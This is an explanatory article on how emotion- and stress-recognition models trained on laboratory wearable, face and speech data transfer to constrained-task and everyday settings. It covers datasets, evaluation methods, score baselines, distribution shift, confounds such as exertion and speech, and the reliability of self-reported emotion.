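# How emotion-recognition models transfer between laboratory, constrained-task and in-the-wild data

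## What are laboratory, constrained and in-the-wild emotion data, and how is transfer between them tested?

Emotion recognition, also called affect detection, is the use of a computer model to infer a person's emotional state or stress from measured signals such as skin conductance, pulse, facial movement or tone of voice. It is a central task of affective computing, the field that builds machines to recognise and respond to human emotion. Developers train these models on recordings labelled with states such as "stressed" or "calm". Most of these recordings come from laboratories. Some come from realistic activities that follow a researcher's script, and others from everyday life or from photographs, films and speech not made for research. Transfer is how well a model trained on one of these kinds of data works on another.

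Transfer matters in practice because hardly anyone who wears an emotion-sensing watch will do so under the conditions in which its developers collected their training data. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act argues for a ban on emotion inference at work and in education, except for medical and safety uses. It lists "the limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" among the key shortcomings of such systems (European Commission, *Recital 44*).

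### What goes into a model and what comes out

Research on wearables relies heavily on two signals. Electrodermal activity (EDA) is the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. It has a slowly changing level, with short peaks on top that follow a stimulus. Photoplethysmography (PPG) shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which changes with each pulse of blood. Peaks in the PPG signal mark heartbeats, and the time between them gives heart rate and heart rate variability.

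Developers usually cut the recording into windows, often 60 seconds long, and compute a few dozen numbers, called features, from each window. These include mean skin conductance, the number of short conductance peaks, mean heart rate and the variation in time between heartbeats. A classifier then maps the features to a label. Deep networks can instead work directly on the raw signal. For faces, the features may be action units, which are coded movements such as raising the lip corners. For voices, they include pitch, loudness and small irregularities in both.

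None of these signals is an emotion. Conductance and heart rate also go up when someone climbs the stairs.

A model's output may be a category, such as anger or fear, or a position on two scales. Can, Mahesh and André (2023), in *Approaches, applications, and challenges in physiological emotion recognition*, trace the two-scale scheme to the psychologist James Russell, whose circumplex model places emotions on a plane. One axis is valence, how pleasant or unpleasant the state is, and the other is arousal, how activated the person is. Most studies of transfer divide each scale in two, so the model chooses only between high and low arousal, or between positive and negative valence. Stress detection is also a two-way choice, between stress and no stress. Dividing the scales makes datasets comparable, but it gives anger and fear the same labels, because both are unpleasant and activated.

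### Three settings, with one dataset for each

WESAD is the standard laboratory example. In *Introducing WESAD, a Multimodal Dataset for Wearable Stress and Affect Detection*, Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues (2018) recorded 15 graduate students, 12 of them men, at the team's own research facility. Each wore an Empatica E4, a research wristband that measures EDA and PPG, and a chest belt with further sensors. In a session of about two hours, participants read magazines for 20 minutes as a neutral baseline and watched eleven funny clips lasting six and a half minutes in total. They also took the Trier Social Stress Test, in which they gave a five-minute speech about their strengths and weaknesses to three supposed human-resources specialists and then counted down from 2023 in steps of 17, starting again after every mistake. A guided breathing meditation followed both the clips and the stress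 test, and the order of the two varied between participants. Each window of data is labelled by the part of the session it came from.

Constrained-task data come from activities that resemble real life but whose limits are set by researchers. *The ForDigitStress Dataset* (Heimerl, Prajod and colleagues, 2024) describes mock online job interviews with 40 young adults. Participants sent in a CV and named their dream job, and the interviewer, who sat in another room, prepared critical questions to match. The interviewer cut short their self-introductions, asked why they had chosen their outfit, and told them to sell a pen. A guide fixed the topics, but the conversation was otherwise open. The team recorded video, sound and eye tracking, and used an IOM biofeedback sensor to record PPG and EDA. Two psychologists then marked stress and emotions frame by frame. The team also took six saliva samples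 from each participant to measure cortisol, a stress hormone. Average cortisol was highest five minutes after the interview and had returned to baseline half an hour later. This is good evidence that the interviews caused stress, but it cannot link the stress to a particular question.

DAPPER is an in-the-wild dataset with no assigned task. Shui, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A dataset of daily ambulatory psychological and physiological recording for emotion research*, followed 142 Chinese volunteers aged 18 to 31 through five working days. Of these, 88 wore a custom-made wristband that recorded PPG, EDA and movement from 9 a.m. to 11 p.m. An app prompted all participants six times a day, at random moments at least 90 minutes apart, to report how they had felt over the past half hour. At 11 each night they also reconstructed the day as six to nine events and rated each one. The scales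 for valence and arousal ran from 1 to 5. The data are "in the wild" in the sense of being unscripted, but they don't cover a broad range of people, since most reports came from dormitories, classrooms and department buildings.

The wristband data are also less reliable than laboratory data. A heart rate of exactly 40 in the DAPPER files can mean either a slow pulse or a sensor that lost contact, and users have to guess which.

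Face and speech datasets fall along a similar range, although the match is loose. Faces may be posed (someone pulls an angry face on request), spontaneous, or found online. Saganowski and colleagues (2022, *Emognition dataset*) recorded spontaneous expressions by filming the upper bodies of people wearing sensors as they watched ten film clips. Speech may be acted, elicited or natural. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) describes an elicited dataset in which 28 participants watched videos and spoke monologues on emotional topics, once during final exams and once afterwards (one came only for the exam session).

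Posed faces and acted speech are in one respect less realistic than WESAD, because actors don't have to feel the emotion they show, while most people who face a stress test do feel stressed. Among in-the-wild datasets, onlookers label photographs from the web because the people in them can seldom be asked what they felt, while everyday wearable datasets rely on the wearer's own report.

The boundaries between the settings are conventions. *ForDigitStress* (Becker, Heimerl and André, 2023) presents the same job interview as a "newly developed laboratory stressor". *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 19 wearable datasets, classifies it as a constrained task but, in its discussion, lists it among the datasets from well-designed laboratories. The exam-period recordings took place in arranged sessions with film clips, yet Heimerl and colleagues list them with real-world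 stressors because the exams were real. *FEEL*'s findings about "constrained data" cover only three datasets: the job interview and two others that consist largely of physical activity and set tests, including lifting chairs, running, cycling and mental arithmetic.

### Who decides what the person felt

Settings differ in how emotions are labelled as much as in the signals recorded. The easiest method bases the label on the stimulus, so everyone taking a stress test is labelled as stressed. This gives exact start and end times but assumes that everyone reacted as intended.

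WESAD allows a check on that assumption, because Schmidt and colleagues also collected questionnaires. On average, participants rated their arousal at 2.5 after the magazines (the baseline), 3.0 after the funny clips and 6.8 after the stress test. The stress label therefore marks a much larger change in reported arousal than the amusement label does. Consistent with this, the classifiers had trouble telling amusement from baseline.

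Researchers who reuse a dataset can widen the gap between its labels and what participants reported feeling. To give every dataset the same two-way labels, Singh and colleagues counted both amusement and stress in WESAD as high arousal. They labelled the magazine-reading period as negative valence, like stress, because participants may have been anxious about what was coming. But participants had rated its valence at 6.7, much closer to the amusement clips (7.5) than to the stress test (4.5). A model that predicted their reported feelings perfectly would therefore make errors when scored against these labels. In ScientISST MOVE, a dataset of everyday movements, the same team labelled running and jumping as unpleasant and greeting someone as pleasant, without any reports of how participants felt.

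Self-reports come closest to what most people mean by an emotion, but they are sparse and slow. Shui and colleagues obtained about 27 prompted reports per person over five days, with each rating covering half an hour in which the wearer may have been bored, then annoyed, then amused. After they matched reports to usable wristband data, 1,475 segments remained. The strongest link they highlight between signal and feeling was a weak one, an average within-person correlation of 0.17 between fluctuation in heart rate and feeling "active". This result comes from simple summaries of the signal, so a better model might extract more, but probably not enough to match laboratory scores. Researchers also have to choose how much signal to assign to each rating. Singh and colleagues attached each DAPPER rating to everything from two hours before the prompt to fifteen minutes after it.

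The remaining option is to have observers label the emotion. They can do this second by second, which participants cannot do while being interviewed, but they can judge only from what they see and hear. The two psychologists who labelled ForDigitStress first marked visible and audible signs, such as restlessness in the chair, then added the moments that participants afterwards described as stressful, so their labels combine observation and self-report. Heimerl and colleagues report strong agreement between the two raters, with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, above 0.7 for every label. They describe this calculation after a step in which the raters discussed and reconciled their differences, so kappa is probably higher than it would have been for independent labels.

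Label type and setting tend to go together. In the collection of Singh and colleagues, all four datasets from everyday life use self-reports, and ForDigitStress is the only dataset with expert labels. If a model does badly when it moves from the laboratory to daily life, the signals may have changed, or the label may have changed from whether a person was taking a stress test to whether they reported stress on their phone.

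### Four tests, from easy to demanding

The easiest test is a random split, in which the developer shuffles all the windows of a dataset, trains on most of them and tests on the rest. This test is almost useless when the windows overlap. Most of WESAD's physiological windows are 60 seconds long and start a quarter of a second apart, so neighbouring windows share 59.75 seconds of data, and almost every test window has a near-duplicate in the training set. Each participant also appears in both sets. A high score therefore shows that the classifier can fit these recordings, but not that it would work on anyone else, or even on the same person a week later.

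A leave-one-subject-out test removes that leak. The developer trains the model on all participants but one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for every participant. Schmidt and colleagues evaluated WESAD this way and reached 93% accuracy for stress against non-stress. With one of their classifiers and all the bodily signals, accuracy for single participants ranged from 82% to 100%. This test shows whether a model works for a new person *in the same study*. The held-out participant watched the same clips, gave the same speech and wore the same devices as everyone in the training set, so anything peculiar to that protocol helps the model in testing as it did in training.

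In a cross-dataset test, the developer trains a model on one dataset and tests it on another. *Stressor Type Matters!* (Prajod, Mahesh and André, 2024) distinguishes this from a combined-dataset test, in which the model is trained on pooled datasets and tested on held-out people from the same pool. Only the cross-dataset test uses data from a study not used in training, so success on it is much better evidence of transfer than any score within a dataset.

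A failed transfer is harder to interpret because the people, device, task and meaning of the labels usually all change together. WESAD and SWELL-KW, a dataset of office work under interruptions and time pressure, differ in the kind of stress, its intensity and the sensor. To separate the effects of these differences, Prajod and colleagues added ForDigitStress and a public-speaking dataset, VerBIO, which both share WESAD's social stress but differ from it in other ways. With enough well-chosen pairs of datasets, a researcher can begin to identify which difference causes the failure.

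Resting heart rates vary between people, so researchers running cross-dataset tests commonly rescale each person's features to that person's own range. Prajod and colleagues did this with about five minutes of neutral data from each participant, which is more sensible than using the whole recording, since a live system would not have it. But the model still gets data from the new person that is known to be calm, which a newly bought watch would not have.

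The leave-one-dataset-out test uses a group of datasets. The developer trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Of the four tests, it sets the highest standard of evidence, because a good result cannot depend on one favourable pair of datasets. It may not be the hardest for the model, which trains on more varied data than in a test with a single source. The conclusions it supports depend on which datasets are in the group. If they all come from laboratories, a good result supports transfer to another laboratory but not to daily life. Singh and colleagues ran this test within each setting and tested transfer between settings separately. An average can hide a dataset on which the model fails completely, so the individual results matter more than the mean.

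### What a score is worth

All these tests end in a number, and the same predictions can yield very different ones. Take a task with two classes, and call one of them positive, say high arousal. *Accuracy* is the share of all cases that the model gets right. *Precision* is the share of its "positive" outputs that are correct, and *recall* is the share of truly positive cases that it finds. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two:

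F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Balanced accuracy* is the share of positives that the model gets right and the share of negatives that it gets right, averaged.

Now take a model that has learned nothing and outputs "positive" every time. Let a share p of the test cases be positive. The model is right on exactly those, so its accuracy is p. Its precision is also p, because all cases receive the output "positive" and a share p of them deserve it. Its recall is 1, since it misses no positive case. Put into the formula, this gives

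F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Balanced accuracy is the average of 100% on the positives and 0% on the negatives, which is 50% whatever p may be.

| Always "positive" | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| F1, positive class | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| F1, averaged over both classes | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% |

A model that ignores the signals gets its highest expected F1 by always answering "positive". Suppose a share p of the examples are positive and the model answers "positive" at random with probability q. Its precision is about p and its recall is about q, so its F1 is about 2pq / (p + q). This increases with q and reaches its maximum, 2p / (1 + p), at q = 1. A model's F1 is evidence that it uses the signals only if it exceeds that maximum.

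The third row of the table gives averaged F1 because many papers compute F1 for each class and average the results. The constant model never outputs "negative", so its F1 for that class is zero and the average is half the positive-class figure, p / (1 + p). This formula matches the WESAD baseline up to rounding. Schmidt and colleagues report that always predicting the majority class, non-stress, would give 69.94% accuracy and an averaged F1 of 41.15%. F1 for the non-stress class alone would be 82%. If a paper doesn't say which kind of F1 it reports, readers can't tell whether a score of 0.6 is good.

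Transfer is harder still to measure because p differs between datasets. Under Singh and colleagues' two-way labelling, 120 of WESAD's 240 segments count as high arousal, as do 505 of 587 in ForDigitStress and 2,244 of 3,001 in DAPPER. The constant model's F1 for high arousal is therefore 0.67 on WESAD, 0.92 on ForDigitStress and 0.86 on DAPPER, so it would seem to improve when moved from WESAD, the laboratory dataset, to either of the others. An F1 of 0.80 for high arousal is well above the constant model's score on WESAD but below it on DAPPER.

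## Why does a model that works in the laboratory fail outside it?

The usual explanation is that the model has overfitted, meaning that it has learned peculiarities of its training data along with the intended pattern. A model can overfit to the sample, for instance by learning a chance pattern among 15 people. It can also overfit to the setting, by learning what stress looks like in one room, on one wristband, during one task.

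A leave-one-subject-out test detects overfitting to the people in the training set, because their quirks don't help the model classify someone new. It can't detect overfitting to the setting, which the held-out participant shares with everyone else in the study. Recruiting more participants for the same study doesn't solve this. If WESAD were ten times as large, it would give a much better estimate of how a classifier performs on graduate students facing that interview panel, but almost no information about how it performs on people riding a bus.

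Some features of a setting, such as the make of the sensor, stay the same all session. They can't help a model tell stress from calm, but training fits the model's thresholds to them. Other features, such as whether the participant is talking, change together with the label. A model can use these to predict the label, and the developer sees only a higher score.

### Types of distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers call any difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets on subjects such as tumour detection and wildlife photographs, covers two kinds. In domain generalisation, the test data come from a domain absent from training, such as a new hospital. In subpopulation shift, the test domains all appear in training but in different proportions. Models trained by standard methods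 did substantially worse under shift on every WILDS dataset, but the team chose the datasets because they showed such a drop, and left out others on which a real shift caused no appreciable drop. A new setting is therefore a reason to test a model again, but doesn't by itself prove that the model will fail.

For emotion recognition it helps to ask which part of the relation between signals and labels has changed. Let x be the features of a window and y its label. The training data follow a joint distribution that factorises in two ways:

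P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Under *covariate shift*, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. The wearer produces signals that were rare in training, but a given signal still indicates the same emotional state. Under *label shift*, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Stress might become rarer, for example, but produce the same signals when it occurs. Under *concept shift*, P(y | x) changes, so the same signal can now have a different correct label.

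A move from the laboratory to daily life usually brings label shift, covariate shift and concept shift together. They differ in how much a developer can do about them from the laboratory. A developer who knows how common stress is in the new setting can correct label shift by changing only the decision threshold. Correcting covariate shift requires training data that cover the new signals. Under concept shift, the model learns a rule from the laboratory data that is wrong in the new setting, and with more laboratory data it only learns that rule more precisely.

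### Movement, heat and loose sensors

The most obvious change is in the signals. Larradet, Niewiadomski and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Emotion Recognition From Physiological Signals in the Wild*, a review of how researchers collect such data, note that PPG is very sensitive to movement of the sensor. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity from the chest, is less affected by movement but less convenient to wear. They also list coffee, eating, posture, air temperature and humidity among the things that can change bodily signals when emotion stays the same. *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors* (2025), which covers four sensors, gives signal quality, preprocessing and placement on the body as reasons why measured stress responses might vary between devices. Everyday conditions also affect video and audio. A turned head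 hides half the face, a desk lamp casts shadows that change the apparent shape of the mouth, and the noise in a café masks the quiet parts of a voice.

Physical exertion is harder to deal with than a loose sensor. A loose sensor often produces data that look wrong, but during exertion a working sensor correctly measures the faster heartbeat.

Bosch (2026), in *Separating Acute Psychological Stress from Physical Exertion in Biometric Signals*, measured the two effects separately. Nineteen people spent eight minutes in each of six conditions: sitting, walking and pedalling a stationary bicycle, each with and without a stressful task. In the task, they heard a number every five seconds and had to judge whether it matched the one three places earlier. They could earn five euros for an accuracy above 70%, and the experimenter frowned and made disapproving noises when they got one wrong. These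 are the average levels of the slow component of EDA, from the 15 people with complete recordings:

| | No task | Stressful task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sitting | 3.38 | 4.44 |
| Walking | 4.86 | 5.46 |
| Cycling | 5.42 | 6.59 |

The task raised skin conductance during every activity, and Bosch found no interaction between task and activity, so the two effects are roughly additive. This makes skin conductance the most promising of the five signals in the study. But people walking with no task had higher average skin conductance than people sitting under stress, so a model that learned its threshold from seated participants would tend to classify the walkers as stressed. Heart rate did even worse, because it depended almost entirely on exertion and the task had no reliable effect on it. The sample was large enough to detect only medium to large effects, so a small one may have been missed.

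If EDA is a model's only input, this is concept shift, because a level of 4.8 suggests stress when the person is at a desk but little when they are walking. Adding an accelerometer turns much of it into covariate shift, since the model can learn, given suitable data, that 4.8 is normal for someone on foot.

Stress detectors mistake exertion for stress even when their developers plan for it. Uendes, Antonides and colleagues (2026), in *Electrocardiogram-Based Mental Stress Detection Amid Everyday Activities Using Machine Learning*, used recordings of 127 people who took several stress tests and also rested, stood, walked, washed dishes and vacuumed. The team trained its models on all of these recordings, with the physical activities labelled "no stress". The better of its two models still recognised only 42% of the windows of walking and housework as unstressed, against 79% for standing, and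 classified the rest as stress. The team had left out treadmill running and stair climbing because maximum heart rate makes them easy to identify, so these errors come from ordinary, moderate activity. It also deliberately withheld movement data, so the result reflects the limits of ECG alone.

*Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol* (Kaya, Athanassopoulou and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error, in which a classifier mistook psychological stress for rest. Six adults came in on three separate days to rest, cycle hard, and take a version of the Trier Social Stress Test. Using heart rate, EDA and wrist movement, the classifier identified 83% of the physical stress windows but only 50% of the psychological stress windows, and it labelled the other half as rest. With only six people and ten-minute windows, these percentages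 depend on a handful of windows. The direction is plausible, though, because heart rate reached 176 beats a minute during cycling and 97 in the stress test, so the stress test looks mild next to hard exercise. Adding cortisol from saliva samples raised the share of psychological stress windows identified to 83%, but a wrist sensor can't collect saliva. WESAD contains no exercise, so a score on it doesn't show whether a model can distinguish physical from psychological stress.

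### Reactions in the laboratory and in life

Even if the sensors were perfect and the wearer sat still, the body might react differently to a staged stressor than to a real one. Can and colleagues point out that people can tell artificial stimuli from events that matter to them, and react accordingly. Ethics committees usually allow only mild methods of inducing negative emotions, as Larradet and colleagues note, so laboratory datasets contain little strong anger or grief. Some volunteers also find it stressful to take part in a study, so the calm periods may not be very calm, which can narrow the dataset's range further. *Quantifying Mental Stress Using Cardiovascular Responses* (2025), a review, names the examiners as a possible source of extra stress.

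Direct comparisons are scarce, and they don't all agree. Larradet and colleagues describe two that found differences. Wilhelm and Grossman (2010) compared laboratory stress with real events, such as watching a football match, and found that heart rate was significantly higher during the match. Xu and colleagues (2017) found that EDA, heart and muscle signals differed greatly between the laboratory and daily life, and that relying on laboratory data gave recognition rates of only 17% to 45%. Those rates are hard to judge without knowing how many states the model had to choose between. *Individual differences in parasympathetic nervous system reactivity in response to everyday stress* (2024) also cites earlier work to argue that findings on reactions to laboratory stress don't carry over to natural settings.

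In contrast, Dikecligil and Mujica-Parodi found that laboratory results strongly predicted responses during a skydive session. In their study, which Larradet and colleagues also describe, they measured the heart rate variability of 33 people in two short laboratory experiments with emotional pictures, during 24 hours in hospital, and over three hours that included the participants' first tandem skydive.

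These findings are compatible because a correlation across people shows only that those who react most to pictures also react most in an aeroplane. It could be perfect even if every reaction in the aeroplane were three times as large. A classifier with a fixed threshold, however, depends on reactions being a similar size in both settings. The skydive study is therefore a good reason to think that a laboratory session could help calibrate a device to its wearer, but a much weaker reason to expect thresholds learned in a laboratory to work unchanged outside it. A supervised skydive is also an unusually strong stressor, and milder ones, such as a tense email, may not produce such an orderly pattern of reactions.

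The type of stressor affects how well a model transfers, even within one laboratory. Uendes and colleagues trained their models on all the stress tests but one, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each test. The laboratory and equipment stayed the same, so neither can explain a drop in accuracy. The models transferred adequately to most unfamiliar stressors but poorly to the social one, in which participants learned that they would soon have to sing. The other tests were reaction-time, arithmetic and reasoning tasks, so the models may have learned the body's response to mental effort better than its response to the prospect of embarrassment. The result for the social stressor is less certain than the others because it relies on only one minute of data from each participant, recorded while they waited to sing.

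### Shortcuts in the protocol

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to emotion. In stress research, the best-documented possible shortcut is speech. WESAD participants spoke during the stress test and were silent while reading magazines and watching clips. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may have partly learned to distinguish speaking from silence.

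The team's own results give reason for this concern. Breathing was the best single signal, distinguishing stress from non-stress with 88% accuracy. In a decision tree trained on all the sensors, the most important feature by a wide margin was how much the length of exhalations varied. Speech also affects this feature, because people talk while breathing out, which lengthens some exhalations and not others.

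The second most important feature was average heart rate, which also responds to talking. *Speech Detection via Respiratory Inductance Plethysmography, Thoracic Impedance, Accelerometers, and Gyroscopes* (2025) reports that speaking affected heart rate more than the mental stressor under study did, and more than changes in posture, which researchers usually treat as the more serious confounder. The paper also lists blood pressure and skin conductance responses among the measures that change during speech, so leaving out the breathing belt wouldn't solve the problem.

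*Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies* (2024) calls it "problematic" to compare a silent baseline with the speech part of the Trier test, at least for measures of heart rate variability that depend on breathing. It recommends using periods when the participant is silent, such as the preparation time, or adding a baseline in which people speak without stress. WESAD has no such baseline, so the 93% accuracy of its best classifier may partly reflect detection of speech rather than stress, to an unknown extent. In daily life, a model that relied on speech would report stress during a friendly phone call and miss it in a student silently dreading an exam.

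Schmidt and colleagues did guard against two other shortcuts. In each condition about half of the participants stood and half sat, so a classifier could not infer the label from posture alone. The team also trained classifiers on accelerometer data alone, and the best reached 74% accuracy, against 70% for always answering "non-stress". They conclude that their classifiers had not merely learned characteristic movements. This is convincing for large movements such as fidgeting or gesturing, but less so for speech. The speech-detection work found that an accelerometer on the upper breastbone picks up talking very well, but WESAD's movement features were simple summaries of five-second stretches from a wristband and a chest belt, and may have missed talking.

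A model trained on WESAD could use time as a shortcut, because the baseline always came first and supplies 53% of the windows. Only the amusement and stress blocks changed order between participants. Signals can drift during a session as skin sensors warm up, sweat collects under electrodes and people settle into their chairs, so a model that learned "early in the session means calm" would label every baseline window correctly. Wrist temperature is among the five most important features in the decision tree, and it may partly record how long the wristband had been on. However, temperature alone did no better than the constant guess, so its link with time can't explain much of the accuracy. The design is common. The protocol in *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors* also opens with ten minutes of rest, followed by mental arithmetic, sudden loud noises and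 a hand in ice water, with only the order of the first two tasks randomised. Adding a neutral block late in the session would be an easy check, since a model that depends on time would tend to label it as stress.

### How common stress is

Even a model with no shortcuts can become nearly useless when the frequency of stress changes. Take a detector with 90% sensitivity, meaning that it catches 90% of stressed windows, and 90% specificity, meaning that it correctly passes over 90% of calm ones. If a share π of the windows are stressed, its precision is

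precision = 0.9π / (0.9π + 0.1(1 − π))

If half of 1,000 time windows are stressed, a detector that catches 90% of the stressed windows and raises false alarms on 10% of the calm ones gives 450 correct alerts and 50 false ones, so its precision is 90%. If only 5% of the windows are stressed, the same detector gives 45 correct alerts and 95 false ones, and its precision falls to about 32%. Its balanced accuracy is 90% in both cases. At the 5% rate, over a 16-hour day cut into one-minute windows, the wearer would get about 43 correct alerts and 91 false ones.

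Laboratory datasets are much closer to the first case. Stress makes up 30% of the windows in WESAD and 46% of those that Uendes and colleagues used. The 5% is only an illustration, because the true share in daily life depends on the person and on how stress is defined.

If only the frequency of stress differs between the laboratory and home, Bayes' rule gives the correction. Going from equal classes to 5% stress divides the odds of stress by 19. A 90% probability in the laboratory means odds of 9 to 1, which become 9 to 19 at home, or a probability of 32%. A window needs a laboratory probability above 95% to be more likely stressed than not at home. A developer can raise the threshold to match, but the detector will then miss more real stress. Keeping both sensitivity and precision at 90% when stress is this rare would take a specificity of about 99.5%.

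The example also assumes that false alarms are equally likely at all times, which the results on exertion contradict. Suppose that 10 of every 100 windows in a day contain walking or housework without stress. At the 58% false-alarm rate that Uendes and colleagues found for such activity, those ten windows alone would produce about six false alerts, more than the five windows of real stress.

### What the label means

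Outside the laboratory, the label usually comes from the wearer's report instead of the task a researcher set. That report depends on how well the wearer noticed and remembered the feeling, and on how they chose to describe it.

Larradet and colleagues list many ways in which self-reports of emotion go wrong. People forget to report an emotion, give only rough times for when it began and ended, or play it down because they don't want to admit to being sad or scared. When prompts are far apart, people's answers draw less on particular events and more on their general beliefs about themselves. Frequent prompts annoy people, which can make their answers worse. People also misread the scales. In a study by Healey and colleagues (2010), participants' ratings of valence and arousal did not correlate with their own written comments, apparently because they took the centre of the two-dimensional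 map to mean no arousal when it meant a medium amount.

In the largest recent test of how well a commercial watch tracks felt stress, *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) gave students in the Netherlands a Garmin watch for 85 days and asked them four times a day to rate the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. The watch computes a stress score from 0 to 100 using heart rate, heart rate variability and activity. Among the 730 students with enough data for this analysis, each extra point of reported stress went with an extra 0.49 points on the watch. Going from "not at all" to "very much" stressed would correspond to a rise of about 3 points out of 100. The standardised association was 0.026, and reported stress explained about 0.1% of the variation in the watch's score, far less than time of day did.

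The estimated slopes also varied between students around that average, with a standard deviation of 1.29. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, as the statistical model assumes, roughly a third of the students had a *lower* watch score when they felt more stressed.

Siepe and colleagues found no strong link between the watch's score and the ratings over any time window they tried, so matching each rating to the wrong stretch of signal probably doesn't explain the weak result. They tested 15 combinations of window length and placement, averaging the score over periods from 15 minutes to four hours before, around or after the prompt. The slope ranged from 0.17 to 0.67, a factor of about four, so results from studies that use different windows should be compared with caution.

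Garmin's stress formula is secret, and nothing suggests that Garmin fitted it to this question, so a model trained on the raw signals might do better. The study also excluded people with moderate or severe depression, and the average stress rating was only 2.43, so there was little high stress to detect. Faulty watches probably don't fully explain the result, because the same watches' sleep measures showed robust associations with self-reports. The watch's "body battery" score tracked reported tiredness only weakly, though about three times as closely as its stress score tracked reported stress.

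Reviews also find that self-reported stress is not reliably linked to bodily measures. *The association between self-reported stress and cardiovascular measures in daily life* (Vaessen, Rintala and colleagues, 2021) collected 135 analyses from 36 studies. In 35% of the analyses, self-reported stress and the cardiovascular measure were related in the expected direction at a significant or marginally significant level. Weber and colleagues reviewed 104 daily-life studies and found a positive association between stress and bodily response in only about half, according to *Real-Time Stress Experiences and Physiological and Psychological Responses Among LGBTQ+ Young Adults* (2026). These counts don't measure how strong the link is, because a small study can miss a real effect. But 35% is well above what chance alone would produce, so some relation probably exists. *Assessing Minority Stress and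 Physiological Response Through Ecological Momentary Assessment and Sensors* (2025) similarly notes that heart rate variability generally falls when people report more stress, though often only slightly.

The link between felt stress and the body's response is unreliable even in the laboratory, so the messiness of daily life may not be the only reason models fail outside it. Vaessen and colleagues cite an earlier review of a standardised social stress test in which only 25% of studies found an association between reported stress and cardiovascular measures. They also cite experiments in which researchers suppressed participants' autonomic nervous systems, which control heart rate and sweating, and the participants reported as much stress as before. People can evidently feel stressed without the usual bodily response. *Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life* (2026) treats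 bodily and felt stress as distinct processes that run on different timescales.

A classifier can identify the stress test with 93% accuracy even if its output indicates little about how stressed any particular person felt, because the labels did not depend on how stressed people felt. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy outside the laboratory occurs because the model is tested on a different and harder task.

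### A bound on transfer

A theorem makes these distinctions more precise. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, consider a model h that a developer trains on source data S and uses on target data T. They prove that

error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The term d(S, T) measures how much the source and target signals differ, ignoring their labels. Any two models of the type in question disagree with each other at some rate on the source and at some rate on the target. Half of d is the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs of models. The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best joint model, which is the model of this type with the smallest sum of source error and target error.

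The proof compares h with the best joint model, h\*. On the target, the error of h is at most the error of h\* plus the rate at which the two models disagree. That rate is at most ½ d higher than their disagreement rate on the source. Wherever the models disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their error rates there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

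Movement artefacts, a new sensor and a warmer room mostly increase d, while differences in what the labels mean increase λ. Suppose that signals in the laboratory and at home had the same distribution, so that d is zero, but the laboratory label and the wearer's own report differed for 30% of signals. This could happen because some people enjoy public speaking and others feel despair while sitting quietly at a desk. A model gives one answer per signal, so on each of those signals it would be wrong under at least one of the two labellings. Its error rates on source and target would therefore add up to at least 30%, which makes λ at least 0.3. A model that learned the laboratory labels perfectly would get exactly 30% of the target wrong.

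More laboratory data helps the model reproduce the laboratory labels, which reduces its error on the laboratory data (S), but the disagreement between the labellings stays at 30%. Making the two sets of signals look alike doesn't reduce this disagreement either, because it only affects the difference between the signals (d).

The theorem gives an upper limit, so a large λ means only that it no longer guarantees good transfer. λ can also be large for reasons unrelated to the laboratory. If no model can predict self-reports from wristband data, the best joint model will have a high error on the target, and so will a model trained entirely on daily-life data. A study that measures how much performance is lost by moving between settings should therefore compare the transferred model with one trained on the target data. Comparing it only with its own laboratory score mixes the loss from transfer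 with the difficulty of the new task.

### Do emotions have a bodily signature?

Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist, rejects the assumption that emotions such as anger and fear each have a bodily pattern beneath the confounds. In her theory of constructed emotion, "anger" names a varied set of states that need not share a bodily or facial pattern. An angry driver may shout and an angry employee may sit very still, because the body does what each situation requires. On this view, a model that recognises anger in one laboratory has learned how people respond when that laboratory makes them angry, and they may respond differently elsewhere.

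Can and colleagues trace the dispute over whether emotions have distinct bodily responses to Walter Cannon, who argued that different emotions can produce the same arousal, such as a faster heartbeat. Paul Ekman and colleagues later answered with experiments in which autonomic responses did differ between emotions.

Meta-analyses give Barrett considerable support. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018), to which Barrett contributed, combined 202 laboratory studies of autonomic responses to emotion. About 59% of the bodily measures increased on average across the emotion categories, but the pattern of increases did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and responses varied a good deal within each category. *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) examined how often the six classic emotions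 occur together with the facial expressions that Ekman's theory predicts. The average effect size for co-occurrence was 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were included. The correlation between the intensity of the feeling and the intensity of the expression was 0.30.

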